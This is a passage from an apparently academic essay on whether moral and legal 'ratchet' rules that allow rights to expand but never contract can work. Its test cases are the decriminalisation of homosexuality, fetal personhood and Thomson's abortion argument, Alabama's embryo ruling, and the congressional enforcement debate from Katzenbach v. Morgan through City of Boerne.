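The larger problem is that many prohibitions should be lifted. Slavery depended on laws that forbade enslaved people to leave, so this rule would have prevented its abolition. It also rules out demoralization, which Sauer discusses under the heading "fewer bad norms". From the 1930s, for example, Hollywood's production code kept interracial relationships off the screen, and a scene in *Spartacus* was cut because it alluded to homosexuality. John Locke argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists because he thought nobody could trust them. People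 used to consider life insurance scandalous because it put a price on human life and, supposedly, made wives wish their husbands dead.

A defender might allow repeal when a prohibition protects nobody, but supporters of these prohibitions nearly always thought they protected somebody. The critics of life insurance worried about husbands, and Locke worried about everyone who had to rely on an atheist's promises. To use the exception, a society has to decide whether such worries have any basis, and it might make the kind of mistake the rule was meant to guard against.

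Sauer mentions several reasons why bad norms last. Some norms benefit a small but powerful group. In other cases most people would like to drop the norm but don't know that others agree, or nobody wants to be the first to break it. The prohibitions rule would be another reason for all these norms to last.

There are still reasons to consider the likely consequences before repealing a norm. Buchanan and Powell think an unjust society may be right to keep its norm against unmarried women having children if poor single mothers there are unlikely to get much help. Sauer argues similarly that disapproval of drugs helps some people stay away from them, and that if it disappears, the people who find it hardest to make good decisions by themselves may suffer most. These arguments don't support a rule against ever repealing a norm, because sometimes a norm will turn out to do more harm than good.

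Buchanan and Powell also argue that any account of moral progress should be provisional, because people have often been wrong about morality and probably still are. People who want a ratchet often start from the same thought. But if they take their own fallibility seriously, they should also expect to have condemned some things wrongly, and the prohibitions rule stops them from correcting those mistakes.

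### How the rules treat the decriminalisation of homosexuality

The Sexual Offences Act 1967 ended the criminal ban, in England and Wales, on sex in private between two consenting men aged 21 or over. In 2003 new regulations forbade employers to discriminate against people because of their sexual orientation. Most supporters of gay rights see these as two stages of the same advance, but the 1967 Act lifted a prohibition and the 2003 regulations created one. The rules treat them as follows:

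| Rule | Lifting the ban in 1967 | Forbidding discrimination at work in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weight | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weight as a share | Forbidden if gay men's share rose | Forbidden if gay people's share rose |
| Claims | Allowed if men owed the old duty to no one | Allowed |
| Claims and liberties | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Prohibitions | Forbidden | Allowed |

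The prohibitions rule treats the first reform as a contraction and the second as an expansion. But the 1967 Act also limited what other people could do. A policeman who had been free to arrest a man for what he did in his own bedroom would now wrong him by doing so. Because the policeman lost that liberty, the claims-and-liberties rule forbids the Act. The Act can accurately be described either as a new protection against the police or as the end of an old criminal prohibition.

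Under the claims rule, the answer depends on whether anyone had a claim that gay men abstain from sex. Most supporters of the Act thought that what two men did in private was nobody else's business, in which case nobody lost a claim. The judge Patrick Devlin had argued in 1959 that a society may punish private immorality to protect the shared morality that holds it together. If he was right, perhaps the public did have a claim, and Parliament took it away. The rule can't settle this disagreement, because applying it requires first deciding whether the public had a claim.

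Even the new prohibitions can be a problem for the claims rule. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a Christian couple who ran a hotel in Cornwall had broken the law by refusing a double room to two men in a civil partnership. Before rules on such services came into force in 2007, the owners had a claim to keep the two men out of the room, which the rules removed to give the men a claim of their own.

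Sauer lists gay rights under gains in equality, and changes in sexual morality under demoralization. He thinks we needn't choose between such descriptions, because one reform can be progress in several ways at once. That is reasonable if we only want to say that the reform was good. But anyone following a ratchet has to choose, because the rule allows expansions and forbids contractions.

Ruiz presents a dilemma for people who think that all moral progress consists in expanding the circle. If expanding the circle means giving standing to beings that lacked it, the theory leaves out demoralization and much else. If it covers every kind of improvement, "expanding the circle" is just another name for moral progress. Anyone who says that the 1967 Act counts as an expansion because it was an improvement faces a similar problem. Their rule would mean only that a society should never make things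 morally worse. Members of Parliament on both sides in 1967 could have agreed with that, and it wouldn't have helped any of them decide how to vote.

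## Fetal personhood and the pregnant woman's control of her body

Most prohibitions are easy to obey. A carter who may no longer flog his horse only has to put down the whip. But if a fetus has a claim to be kept alive, only the pregnant woman can honour it, and she has to do so with her own body for months. At ten weeks, she can't pass the pregnancy to anyone else, whereas parents who can't look after a newborn can give it up for adoption.

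The pregnant woman also stands to lose a protected liberty, not just a bare one, because other people have a duty not to operate on her, drug her or use her organs without her consent. The law protected the planter's liberties too, but those were liberties to control other people's bodies, and hardly anyone now thinks he was entitled to them. Almost everyone, including most opponents of abortion, thinks a woman is normally entitled to control her own body.

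A duty to stay pregnant would take away a woman's liberty to end her pregnancy and her claim against having her body used. A rule that claims may never be reduced would forbid a state to impose that duty, unless the state had already recognised the fetus's claim. In that case, the rule would forbid the state to withdraw the fetus's claim.

### Do abortion rights widen the circle or narrow it?

Infants and fetuses have moved in and out of moral concern for centuries. Some societies required parents to kill certain infants, while others banned abortion from conception. The forum post *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* quotes Gwern, who sees a dilemma here. If a fetus is human, the millions of abortions each year would cancel out centuries of moral progress. If it isn't, people have changed their minds about a fact and the circle of moral concern hasn't expanded. The poster supported abortion rights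 but wasn't sure they belonged to the expanding circle in the way civil rights do.

One commenter thought this was backwards and argued that abortion closely resembles slavery, marital rape and the killing of animals for meat. In each case, the commenter said, one group gained by doing terrible harm to another. It said that its victims didn't count, perhaps because they lacked certain mental capacities, and that they felt little or no pain. It claimed an inherent right to continue, and told objectors that they could abstain but mustn't stop anyone else. The victims were numerous and had no representatives in government. The commenter concluded that the failure to protect the unborn means either the theory of the expanding circle is wrong about history or our laws are wrong about whom to protect.

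The poster replied that many people do see abortion rights as an expansion, since women have more freedom and fewer restrictions, although this assumes that fetuses don't count. He conceded that abortion rights literally narrow the circle of who gets considered, but he thought rights that feel fundamental were at stake on both sides. A right not to bring into the world a human life that one will be held responsible for seemed to him importantly different from a right to eat meat. And people who think an early fetus is morally like a plant or an amoeba might not see including it in the circle as an expansion.

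The commenter's parallels are real, but most of them would also fit a practice that harmed nobody with moral standing. A gardener gains at the expense of his weeds, which have no vote, denies that they feel pain, and thinks he has every right to pull them up. So the parallels can't show that a fetus has moral standing. They also leave out what stopping requires of the stronger party. A slaveholder could let people go and a husband could leave his wife alone, but a woman who doesn't have an abortion usually has to carry the fetus for months and give birth. Even if fetuses have moral standing, someone still has to show that she owes them this.

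### A right to life and a right to someone's body

Thomson (1971) took up that problem in *A Defense of Abortion*. She didn't believe that a newly fertilised egg is a person, any more than an acorn is an oak tree. But she granted it for the sake of argument, because she thought that opponents of abortion spent their time proving it and hardly any time on what came next. Their reasoning, as she reconstructed it, goes like this:

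1. Every person has a right to life, so the fetus has one.
2. The woman has a right to decide what happens in and to her body.
3. A right to life outweighs a right to decide what happens to one's body.
4. So she may not have an abortion.

In Thomson's counterexample, a society of music lovers kidnaps a woman and connects a famous violinist's circulation to hers, because only she has the right blood type to save him. He will recover in nine months. He is a person with a right to life, so by the same reasoning she has to stay connected to him. Thomson expected readers to find this conclusion outrageous, especially if he needed nine years instead of nine months.

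Thomson then suggested that the right to life is a right not to be killed *unjustly*. It can't be a right to whatever one needs to survive. If only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand could cure Thomson's fever, it would be kind of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to his help. Nor can it be a right never to be killed. Unplugging the violinist kills him, but it isn't unjust and doesn't violate his right to life, because the woman never gave him a right to use her kidneys. An opponent of abortion who has proved that the fetus is a person therefore still has to prove that killing it is unjust, for example by showing that it has a right to use the woman's body.

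Thomson admitted that the word "unjustly" risked circularity, much as moralised definitions of liberty do. If the right to life rules out only unjust killing, we can't use it to determine which killings are unjust. But this is a bigger problem for her opponents, who had expected the right to life to settle the question.

Thomson defended a woman's right to detach herself from the fetus, but not a right to have it killed if it survives. She thought that if pregnancy lasted only an hour and did no harm, it would be indecent for a woman to refuse the fetus the use of her body, even after a rape. She also thought it would be indecent to have an abortion in the seventh month just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. Yet she didn't infer that the fetus has a right to the woman's body in such cases. In her analogy, a boy who owns a box of chocolates and gives his little brother none is greedy and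 callous, but the brother has no claim to any. So Thomson accepted moral prohibitions on some abortions even where the fetus has no claim to the woman's body.

Seven years later, a Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas decided a rather similar case, *McFall v. Shimp* (1978). Robert McFall had a rare bone marrow disease, and his cousin David Shimp was the only suitable donor found. Shimp refused to donate, so McFall asked the court to order him to have more tests and eventually give marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible" but denied the request. He held that the common law requires nobody to rescue anybody, and that if society forced people to give up living tissue, there would be no clear place to stop. McFall died about two weeks later.

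Thomson had already pointed out in 1971 that no American state required a man to give a stranger in danger even the least help that decency demanded, such as phoning the police, while most states required women to carry pregnancies to term. She thought opponents of abortion should either campaign for laws requiring everyone to be a Good Samaritan or accept the charge of bad faith.

The philosopher David Boonin bases his book *Beyond Roe* (2019) on McFall's case, arguing that abortion should be legal even if the fetus is a person. Being a person gave McFall no right to his cousin's bone marrow, so Boonin thinks it gives a fetus no right to a woman's womb. In her *Review of David Boonin, Beyond Roe*, Greasley (2021) considers a real case a better starting point than Thomson's imagined one, in which someone is kidnapped to keep a violinist alive. But she doubts that McFall's case can capture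 everything that matters about pregnancy. Bone marrow donation doesn't bring new people into existence, and no society has organised work and family life around the expectation that one disadvantaged group will donate.

### Responsibility, parenthood and killing

Neither Shimp nor the kidnapped woman did anything to make someone else depend on them, but most pregnant women chose to have sex, knowing it might lead to pregnancy. Thomson replied that being partly responsible for someone's presence doesn't always give that person a right to stay. If a woman opens a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, he gains no right to use her house, even though she knew there were burglars about. Or suppose people grew from seeds that drifted in the air like pollen. If a seed got past her window screens and took root in the carpet, it would have no right to the house either. Thomson allowed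 that some fetuses might have a right to the woman's body because of how the pregnancy came about, but didn't say which.

Boonin's reply is more exact. Heathwood's *Handout on the Responsibility Objection* (2020) separates two principles that people tend to confuse. Both apply when a foreseeable result of something you chose to do is that someone will die without your help.

- On the first principle, he has a right to your help if he would not have existed had you not acted.
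- On the second, he has a right to your help if he would have existed and been doing fine had you not acted.

The second principle explains why a hunter who accidentally shoots a hiker has to help him. Boonin accepts it, but it doesn't apply to a fetus, which would not have been doing fine if its parents had never met. The first principle does apply, but Boonin thinks it is false. In an earlier book he adapted a case from the philosopher Harry Silverstein, in which a doctor saves a violinist's life with the only drug available. She knows the drug may ruin his kidneys some years later and that only her kidneys could then keep him alive. He would no longer exist if she hadn't acted, but it is hard to believe he has a right to her kidneys.

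Opponents of abortion answer that the doctor helped someone who was already dying, whereas parents create a person and his need at the same time. Suppose a scientist can produce children for infertile couples, but every child will have a heart defect that needs treatment. He surely can't make the children and then leave them untreated. This is a good reply to Boonin because it suggests that creating a needy person sometimes creates a duty to help, though how much help is less clear. Treating the defect might take him time and money, but if a child needed one of his kidneys, many people would hesitate to say that he must donate it.

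Collett (2024) makes a similar case from ordinary law in *Personhood and the Post-Dobbs Abortion Debate*. She is a law professor who directs a pro-life centre at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota. American law seldom requires people to protect strangers, but it does require parents to protect their children, and people who create a risk of harm to protect others from it. Collett thinks both duties apply to most pregnant women. She wants the law to enforce them, with a few exceptions, until someone else can take over, which for now means until birth.

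She also cites Mary Anne Warren for support, even though Warren defended abortion on the ground that a fetus isn't a person. Warren didn't think people may knowingly create a being with full moral rights and then refuse to keep it alive. If Warren was right, Thomson conceded too much by granting that the fetus is a person.

Thomson thought that parents have a special responsibility for a child only if they have accepted that responsibility, as they do when they take a baby home from hospital. Child support laws don't fit this view well, since a man can owe support for a child he took every precaution to avoid having. A defender of Thomson can point out that these laws take only a father's money, and that American courts don't make fathers donate bone marrow to their children. Collett could answer that parental duties cover what children ordinarily need, and that every child needs its mother's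 body at first, while very few ever need their father's marrow.

The Oxford philosopher John Finnis, who replied to Thomson in 1973, thought that special responsibilities were irrelevant. He objected that abortion typically involves an attack on the child's body, and that everyone has a duty not to attack an innocent person in that way. Shimp, by contrast, let McFall die of a disease without attacking him.

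Greasley takes this objection seriously, because both law and morality are much stricter about killing than about failing to save. Some abortions remove a fetus intact before it can survive outside the womb, which is more like unplugging the violinist, while others kill it directly. By the Guttmacher Institute's count, pills accounted for nearly two thirds of American abortions in 2023. They usually end the fetus's support and expel it, so they are more like unplugging than many surgical abortions are. Finnis would still object if the purpose was to kill the child.

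Boonin doesn't think the method matters much. He imagines that Shimp is already attached to a machine that is transferring his marrow to McFall, and that a doctor can free Shimp only by killing McFall painlessly in his sleep. Boonin thinks this would be permissible because McFall has no right to the marrow and would be dead without it, so killing him leaves him no worse off than he has a right to be.

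Greasley disagrees. A woman may have no duty to empty her bank account to save someone from dying on the street, but that doesn't entitle her to kill him if he tries to take the money by force. This seems decisive against Boonin's principle, though a narrower one might survive, since people are often allowed to use more force to protect their bodies than their money. But the usual justification for such force is that the attacker is guilty, and a fetus isn't. Thomson thought a woman trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child would be justified in killing the child before it crushed her, even though the child is innocent, but most pregnancies don't threaten the woman's life.

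### What follows if Thomson is right, and if she is wrong

If Thomson is right, a society could recognise every fetus as a person with full standing and still leave women free to end most pregnancies. The fetus would have a claim not to be attacked by strangers, or killed by anyone if it survived an abortion, but no general claim to stay in the woman's body. The farmer who gave his hens standing could keep them in cages because he gave their interests very little weight. The fetus's interests would have as much weight as anyone's, and the woman could still do something that killed it. So moral concern for one being can grow a great deal without adding much to what another is prohibited from doing.

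How much fetal personhood would restrict a pregnant woman depends partly on medicine. If doctors could move a ten-week fetus to an artificial womb by an operation no worse for the woman than an abortion, Thomson's argument would support her right to end the pregnancy but not a right to insist on the fetus's death.

If Thomson is wrong, a woman who learns that a fetus is a person also learns that she usually has to carry it. Someone with a moralised view of liberty could say that she has lost nothing, because she was never entitled to end the pregnancy, but he would first have to win the arguments about responsibility and killing. On a descriptive view, she loses a great deal, including control over her health, her work and who may touch her. The six-step argument is most persuasive in this case, because concern for the fetus takes from her something she could reasonably expect others to respect.

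### Embryos in Alabama

*Roe v. Wade* (1973), which gave American women a constitutional right to abortion, rested partly on a finding that a fetus is not a person under the Constitution. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and returned abortion law to the states. Some states have since gone further in treating fetuses and embryos as persons.

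The best-known case began in December 2020, when a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, and removed frozen embryos from storage, according to Health Law Weekly's *Alabama Supreme Court Holds Frozen Embryos Are Children Under Wrongful Death Statute* (2024). He dropped the embryos, destroying them. Three couples sued the clinic under an 1872 law that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a child. In *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine*, decided in February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled for the couples by seven votes to two, holding that the law covers all unborn children, wherever they are. The court also relied on a state constitutional amendment about the sanctity of unborn life, according to the Federalist Society's *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C*.

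Thomson's argument doesn't apply directly, because a frozen embryo can stay in a freezer without using anyone's body. But people did lose permissions. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces more embryos than a couple will use, and clinics discard some of them. Within a week of the ruling, several of the state's main clinics, including the one at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had paused treatment for fear of being sued or prosecuted. As a result, even patients who had never wanted to destroy an embryo couldn't have one implanted.

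The legislature responded within weeks by giving IVF providers and patients immunity from civil and criminal liability for the death of an embryo, but it didn't say that embryos weren't children. Duan (2026), in *The Jurisprudence of Proclamation*, overstates the problem when she argues that this leaves clinics in a logically impossible position, since they must treat each embryo as a person while running a process that destroys some of them. A state can call something a child and still refuse to punish the people who discard it, but that status then does very little for an embryo in an IVF clinic. Duan calls this "asymmetrical personhood" and thinks its real function is to restrict people who have already been born.

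### The case for personhood and its critics

By contrast, the Christian legal organisation Alliance Defending Freedom, which advocates personhood, called the ruling a victory for life in *In IVF Case, Alabama Supreme Court Protects Life from Conception* (2024). The three couples had already become parents through IVF, and the ruling let them seek damages for their stored embryos as they could for a child.

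Because an embryo is a living member of the human species and distinct from its mother, Collett thinks anyone who denies that it is a person has to explain why some human beings don't qualify. She argues that *Roe* created a category of human "nonpersons" that had no precedent in American law. Even the courts that upheld slavery treated enslaved people as persons and argued about which rights they had. This is a fair point about *Roe*, but it also shows how little protection personhood can give, since enslaved people could still be legally sold.

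Collett also denies that protecting the fetus has to set it against its mother. She quotes the legal scholar Carter Snead, who criticizes *Roe* for presenting abortion as a "zero-sum conflict between isolated strangers". She thinks the community has to support pregnant women and their families, and cites Texas, which extended public health insurance for new mothers from two months to a year after restricting abortion. Such help can make having a child much less of a burden, but it doesn't let a woman choose whether to continue a pregnancy she doesn't want.

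In *Fetal Personhood Creep*, Heipt and Littell (2025) accuse supporters of fetal personhood of inventing the conflict between a pregnant woman and her fetus. When the law recognises only one person in a pregnancy, the woman makes the medical decisions. If it recognises two, a court or legislature may have to decide whether she can have a cancer treatment that would end the pregnancy. Heipt and Littell also describe patients who lost access to medicines though they weren't pregnant. A pharmacy refused to refill a 14-year-old Arizona girl's prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can also end a pregnancy, and a woman couldn't get medication for a connective tissue disorder because she was of "childbearing age". These cases are better evidence about the fear of abortion laws than about fetal personhood, since a state can ban abortion without declaring a fetus a person. But they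 suggest that a prohibition can deprive people of far more than the acts it forbids.

### Adriana Smith

In February 2025, doctors in Atlanta declared Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse, brain-dead. She was about nine weeks pregnant. Emory University Hospital kept her body on life support, and her family reported that doctors had told them Georgia's abortion law required it. That law bans most abortions after about six weeks and defines an unborn child as a natural person. The state attorney general's office said that the law did not require this, because switching off a dead woman's life support isn't an abortion. Surgeons delivered a very premature boy in June, and the hospital took Smith off life support a few days later. Her mother thought the choice should have been the family's, though she didn't say they would have chosen differently.

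On a descriptive view, the hospital took no liberty from Smith, because she had no options left to lose. It is harder to say that nobody lost a claim. Doctors in the United States need consent before they take a kidney from a dead person, even if someone else will die without it. Smith's body supported her son for nearly four months under what the hospital believed was legal authority.

Arkansas, like Georgia, leaves such decisions uncertain. Heipt and Littell cite a state law that forbids doctors to follow a pregnant patient's instructions to end treatment if the fetus could possibly develop to the point of live birth. The law doesn't specify how doctors should judge what is possible at nine weeks.

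### Prosecutions and the position in 2026

Pregnancy Justice, an organisation that defends people charged with crimes connected to pregnancy, counted at least 210 such prosecutions in the year after *Dobbs*, and at least 412 in the first two years. Its researchers used court and police records and probably missed some cases, because no national register exists. Nearly half of the 412 were in Alabama. In most cases, prosecutors alleged that a woman had used drugs while pregnant, and they usually charged her with child abuse, neglect or endangerment. Very few cases concerned an abortion.

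The figures count charges, not convictions, and they don't show that *Dobbs* caused the prosecutions. Alabama's Supreme Court had already ruled in 2013, nine years before *Dobbs*, that the state's law against exposing a child to drugs also protected unborn children. The figures do show that treating a fetus as a child can create crimes that only pregnant women can commit. In Oklahoma, prosecutors have charged women who held state licences to use medical marijuana. Those women had a strong permission from one branch of the state, but prosecutors argued that pregnancy voided it.

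People still disagree about whether the Constitution should protect the fetus. Duan's 2026 article describes advocates such as Joshua Craddock, who argues that Americans understood "person" to include children in the womb when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. If the Supreme Court agreed, states that now allow abortion might have to restrict it. *Dobbs* didn't decide the point, so for now a fetus can be a person for some purposes in one state but not in another. Collett would like the Constitution to protect the unborn, but reluctantly concludes that they will be safest where voters have agreed to protect them.

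## A constitutional rule that rights may be extended but not cut

In 1981 some opponents of abortion thought they could give the unborn constitutional protection without amending the Constitution. They relied on an earlier decision about Puerto Rican voters, in which the Supreme Court said that Congress may extend certain constitutional rights but may not cut them. This was a version of the claims rule, and it had worked well enough when only a state lost anything.

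### Puerto Rican voters and a footnote

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified after the Civil War, forbids states from taking any person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Section 5 gives Congress the power to enforce these guarantees by appropriate legislation.

In the early 1960s New York required new voters to prove they could read and write English. This shut out many people from Puerto Rico, who were American citizens but had gone to school in Spanish. Congress responded with section 4(e) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which barred states from using a literacy test to turn away anyone who had completed the sixth grade in an American school, whatever language the teachers used. According to *The Constitutionality of the Human Life Bill* (Ruf, 1983), senators added the section from the floor after an hour's debate,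 without holding hearings on it.

Registered voters in New York City challenged the section in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). They had a strong precedent, because seven years earlier the Court had unanimously upheld a literacy test in North Carolina, reasoning that literacy is neutral between races and that such tests are unconstitutional only if officials use them to discriminate. Congress had therefore forbidden New York to do something that the Court thought states could do.

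The Court upheld the section anyway, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan suggested two ways in which Congress might have been enforcing the amendment. Puerto Ricans could use the vote to press for fair treatment from public services, so the section might prevent discrimination even if the test was lawful. Or Congress might have judged that the test was itself unjust discrimination. For Brennan, the Court needed only to "perceive a basis" for that judgment, not to decide whether it was correct. Oxford University Press' *Katzenbach v. Morgan* calls this the more controversial part of his opinion, since it may have allowed Congress to interpret the amendment as well as enforce it.

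Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. If Congress's view of equal protection could prevail over the Court's wherever reasonable people differ, he saw no reason why Congress couldn't also dilute rights that the Court had recognised. Brennan answered in the opinion's tenth footnote that Congress may enforce the amendment's guarantees but has "no power to restrict, abrogate, or dilute" them. Lawyers call this limit the ratchet theory. Under it, a law that let states segregate their schools, for example, would not count as enforcing equal protection.

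Harlan's worry was realistic. On the day it decided *Morgan*, the Court also decided *Miranda v. Arizona*, which required the police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Two years later, Congress passed a law telling federal courts to admit voluntary confessions even if the police hadn't given the warnings. The Supreme Court didn't strike it down until 2000.

Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, turned Harlan's worry into an argument about consistency, which Ruf accepts. If judges should defer to Congress because it is better at finding facts, they should also defer when those facts favour cutting a right. A Senate committee is as good at hearing witnesses on confessions as on voting. This is a good objection to explaining the ratchet by deference alone. But a rule can limit how people use their skills. A trustee may be an excellent judge of investments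 and still have authority only to add to a fund, not to withdraw from it. Such an arrangement makes sense as long as everyone can tell additions from withdrawals.

In *Morgan*, it was fairly easy to extend rights without cutting anyone else's. Hohfeld's scheme also includes powers and immunities. A power is an ability to change what someone else may or must do, and an immunity is freedom from somebody's power. Section 4(e) gave Puerto Ricans an immunity from New York's literacy test, and New York lost a power. But a state has no moral standing, so its loss of power didn't reduce the moral concern given to anyone.

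The people who already had the vote did lose some influence. If a hundred thousand voters join a city's existing million, each of the original million has a slightly smaller share of the total. But nobody is entitled to have other citizens kept from voting, and Brennan's footnote protected constitutional guarantees, not shares of influence.

### The Human Life Bill

In *Roe v. Wade*, Texas defended its abortion ban partly by arguing that a fetus is a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court replied that if this were established, the case against the ban "of course, collapses", because the amendment would then protect the fetus's right to life. The lawyers challenging the ban had conceded this. The Court didn't consider Thomson's argument, published two years earlier, that personhood alone wouldn't settle whether abortion is permissible. It held that "person" in the amendment doesn't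 include the unborn. It also declined to say when life begins, because doctors, philosophers and theologians couldn't agree.

Opponents of abortion could read this as instructions. Stephen Galebach, a young Washington lawyer, followed them in the Human Life Review (1981), where he proposed a statute in which Congress would find a "significant likelihood that actual human life exists from conception". Congress would then declare that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment includes all such life.

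Galebach reasoned that *Roe* had left a gap that only Congress could fill. Judges had said they couldn't decide when life begins, but legislators often have to act without certainty, as when they decide how strictly to regulate new drugs. And *Morgan* allowed Congress to read the Fourteenth Amendment more generously than the Court did. Senator Jesse Helms and Representative Henry Hyde introduced a bill along these lines. It needed only a simple majority in each house, whereas a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. According to Time's *The Battle over Abortion*, the bill's supporters were prepared to lose in court because a defeat would build support for a constitutional amendment.

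The bill seemed to conflict with Brennan's footnote because it appeared to extend the fetus's rights by cutting the woman's. Galebach denied that it cut women's rights. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, not private clinics, so private abortions would remain legal unless a state banned them. States would have to stop paying for abortions and performing them in public hospitals, but the Court had already held that women had no constitutional right to public funding. Congress would only be giving states a strong enough reason to pass their own bans, which Galebach considered not "a contraction of rights, but merely a recognition of reality".

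Galebach was right that the bill by itself would have left women at liberty to have private abortions. But *Roe* had also given them an immunity, because no state could take that liberty away before the fetus could survive outside the womb. The bill would have removed that immunity, and many states were eager to use the power they would have gained. Even if no state had used it, women would have lost something, as a tenant does when her landlord gains the power to evict her whenever he likes.

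Ruf was more candid in accepting that the bill might infringe a woman's right to privacy, but he called this "only incidental" to extending the right to life. He borrowed a test, proposed to a Senate subcommittee by the law professor Basile Uddo, that judges a law by its main purpose. Under this test, the courts should let a law stand if Congress clearly intends to extend a right and cuts another only as a side effect. Ruf thought this would still rule out segregated schools, because the obvious purpose of segregation is to discriminate.

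But legislators can nearly always describe a cut as an extension of something else. A senator who wanted segregated schools could have said he was extending parents' freedom to choose their children's company. One section of the Human Life Bill also fits Ruf's description badly. It would have barred the lower federal courts from issuing orders to stop states from enforcing laws against abortion. This would have given the unborn no new right, and would mainly have made it harder for women to enforce the right they had. Ruf defended only the parts of the bill that defined life and personhood, but he agreed, when discussing another version of the ratchet, that reducing the remedy for a right may abolish the right.

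He also reports an objection to the ratchet itself, from the law professor William Cohen, that extending one right necessarily contracts someone else's. This is very close to the fifth step of the six-step argument. As a claim about people's rights it is too strong, since *Morgan* took a power from New York without taking a constitutional right from any person. But it does hold in many other cases. For example, a law that lets people demonstrate on private land takes away part of the landowner's right to keep them out.

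### New limits on states and freedom from old ones

The legal scholar Lawrence Sager replied to the bill's supporters in *The Shortcut to Outlaw Abortion*, an essay in The New York Review of Books of 25 June 1981. He thought they had confused two different situations. In *Morgan*, the Court had allowed states to do something and Congress then stopped them. In *Roe*, the Court had forbidden states to do something, and the bill would have let them do it. If Congress could do that, it could "inflate or deflate the Constitution like some legal beach ball".

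Sager still had to explain how Congress can enforce an amendment by demanding more than the Court thinks the amendment requires. His answer was that judges hesitate to overrule elected legislatures on the strength of the amendment's vague language. When they decline to recognise a right, they may only mean that judges shouldn't be the ones to impose it, and Congress can then do so. But any right they do recognise is part of the minimum that the Constitution guarantees, and Congress can't go below that minimum.

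This is a better defence of the ratchet than Brennan's, because it gives a reason for treating additions and cuts differently. But it assumes judges err mainly by recognising too few rights. Sometimes, though, they recognise one that nobody should have. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process. Under a strict ratchet, Congress couldn't have cut that right without a constitutional amendment.

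Galebach and Sager also disagreed about why the Court had refused to say when life begins. Galebach took the refusal as judicial modesty, which left the matter to Congress. Sager read it as a holding that the question was too controversial for any government to override a woman's rights by adopting one answer. He pointed out that 46 states had laws severely restricting abortion in 1973, many of them meant to protect fetal life. If a legislative majority could have settled the matter, Texas would have won. Sager's seems the more natural reading of *Roe*, although he granted that the Court could plausibly change its mind if the moral question were somehow settled.

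Cohen's way of limiting Congress leads to the same result. As Ruf describes it, Congress may act only where a state legislature would have had the power to act. New York's legislature could have dropped its English test at any time, so Congress could drop it too. After *Roe*, no state legislature could have banned early abortions or authorised anyone else to ban them, so under this rule Congress could not ban them either.

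Galebach's answer, which he took from Cohen, doesn't depend on how one reads *Roe*. Cohen had warned against making Congress's power depend on whether it reached an issue before the Court did. Galebach wrote that the choice between a woman's right and a fetus's shouldn't depend on "the fortuity of which branch was first in the race". Ruf thinks Congress could have passed a human life bill before *Roe*. If so, a bill passed in 1972 would only have specified whom states had to protect, but the same bill passed in 1974 would have cut a constitutional right. Order mattered in the same way in the village that let its congregation claim the noon bell before the nurse could claim her sleep.

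Sager could reply that someone has to have the final say on constitutional rights, and that in the United States the Supreme Court has it. That is a reasonable answer if the dispute is about authority, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the woman or the fetus ought to have the right.

The bill never became law. The Christian Science Monitor's *As legal scholars see it; Court, Congress, and the Human Life Statute* carried a legal opinion calling the bill's main section "an unconstitutional nullity". According to a report from the time held by the Reagan Library, Helms later reduced the section to a finding by Congress, in a larger bill that also dealt with school prayer. In September 1982 the Senate voted 47 to 46 to set his proposal aside.

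### A church in Boerne

By then the Court had already begun to retreat from *Morgan*. In 1970 it allowed Congress to lower the voting age to 18 for federal elections but not for state ones. According to EBSCO's *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, most commentators think a majority of the justices in the 1970 case rejected Brennan's broad view of Congress's power.

The decisive case was about religion. In 1990 the Court ruled against two men who had been fired and denied unemployment benefits for taking the drug peyote in a Native American religious ceremony. It held that a general law may usually burden someone's religion if it isn't aimed at religion. Congress thought this gave believers too little protection and in 1993 passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which required governments to have a compelling reason for such burdens. The Catholic archbishop of San Antonio relied on the Act when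 the city of Boerne, Texas, refused to let him enlarge a church in a historic district.

In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that Congress had no power to impose the Act on the states. Congress may prevent or remedy violations of the Fourteenth Amendment, but it can't decide what counts as a violation, and its remedies must be proportionate to the wrongs they address. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged that parts of *Morgan* could be read differently, but he didn't think that was the best reading. He worried that if Congress could decide what counts as a violation, shifting majorities could change the Constitution without going through the amendment process.

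Harlan's view largely prevailed thirty-one years later. Congress can't redefine the amendment's guarantees in either direction, so it can't dilute them. It may still forbid a lawful practice to prevent an unlawful one, as Brennan suggested about public services, but only if the danger is serious enough to justify the ban.

Even the archbishop's new right was not a simple addition. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that an atheist who owned a museum or art gallery on the same site couldn't have claimed the exemption, and concluded that the Act unconstitutionally favoured religion.

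### When a floor is also a ceiling

American lawyers still use another rule that allows rights to be extended but not cut. Bannon (2025), in *Foreword*, calls federal rights "a floor, not a ceiling" because state constitutions and state courts may give people more protection than federal law does, but not less.

Ruf illustrates Cohen's objection with a case in which a guard told high school students to leave the PruneYard shopping centre in California, where they were collecting petition signatures. The federal Constitution gave them no right to stay on private property, but California's highest court held that the state constitution did, and the US Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1980. The owner lost some control over his land, but the Court found that this did not violate his rights under the federal Constitution.

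If it had guaranteed him that control, the students would have lost. CALI's *State Constitutions*, a chapter in a law casebook, notes that a state right can't infringe a federal one. In *Conflicts of Rights* (2012), the legal scholar Ofer Raban argued that the slogan about floors and ceilings fails whenever rights conflict, because a federal minimum for one party also caps what a state can give the other.

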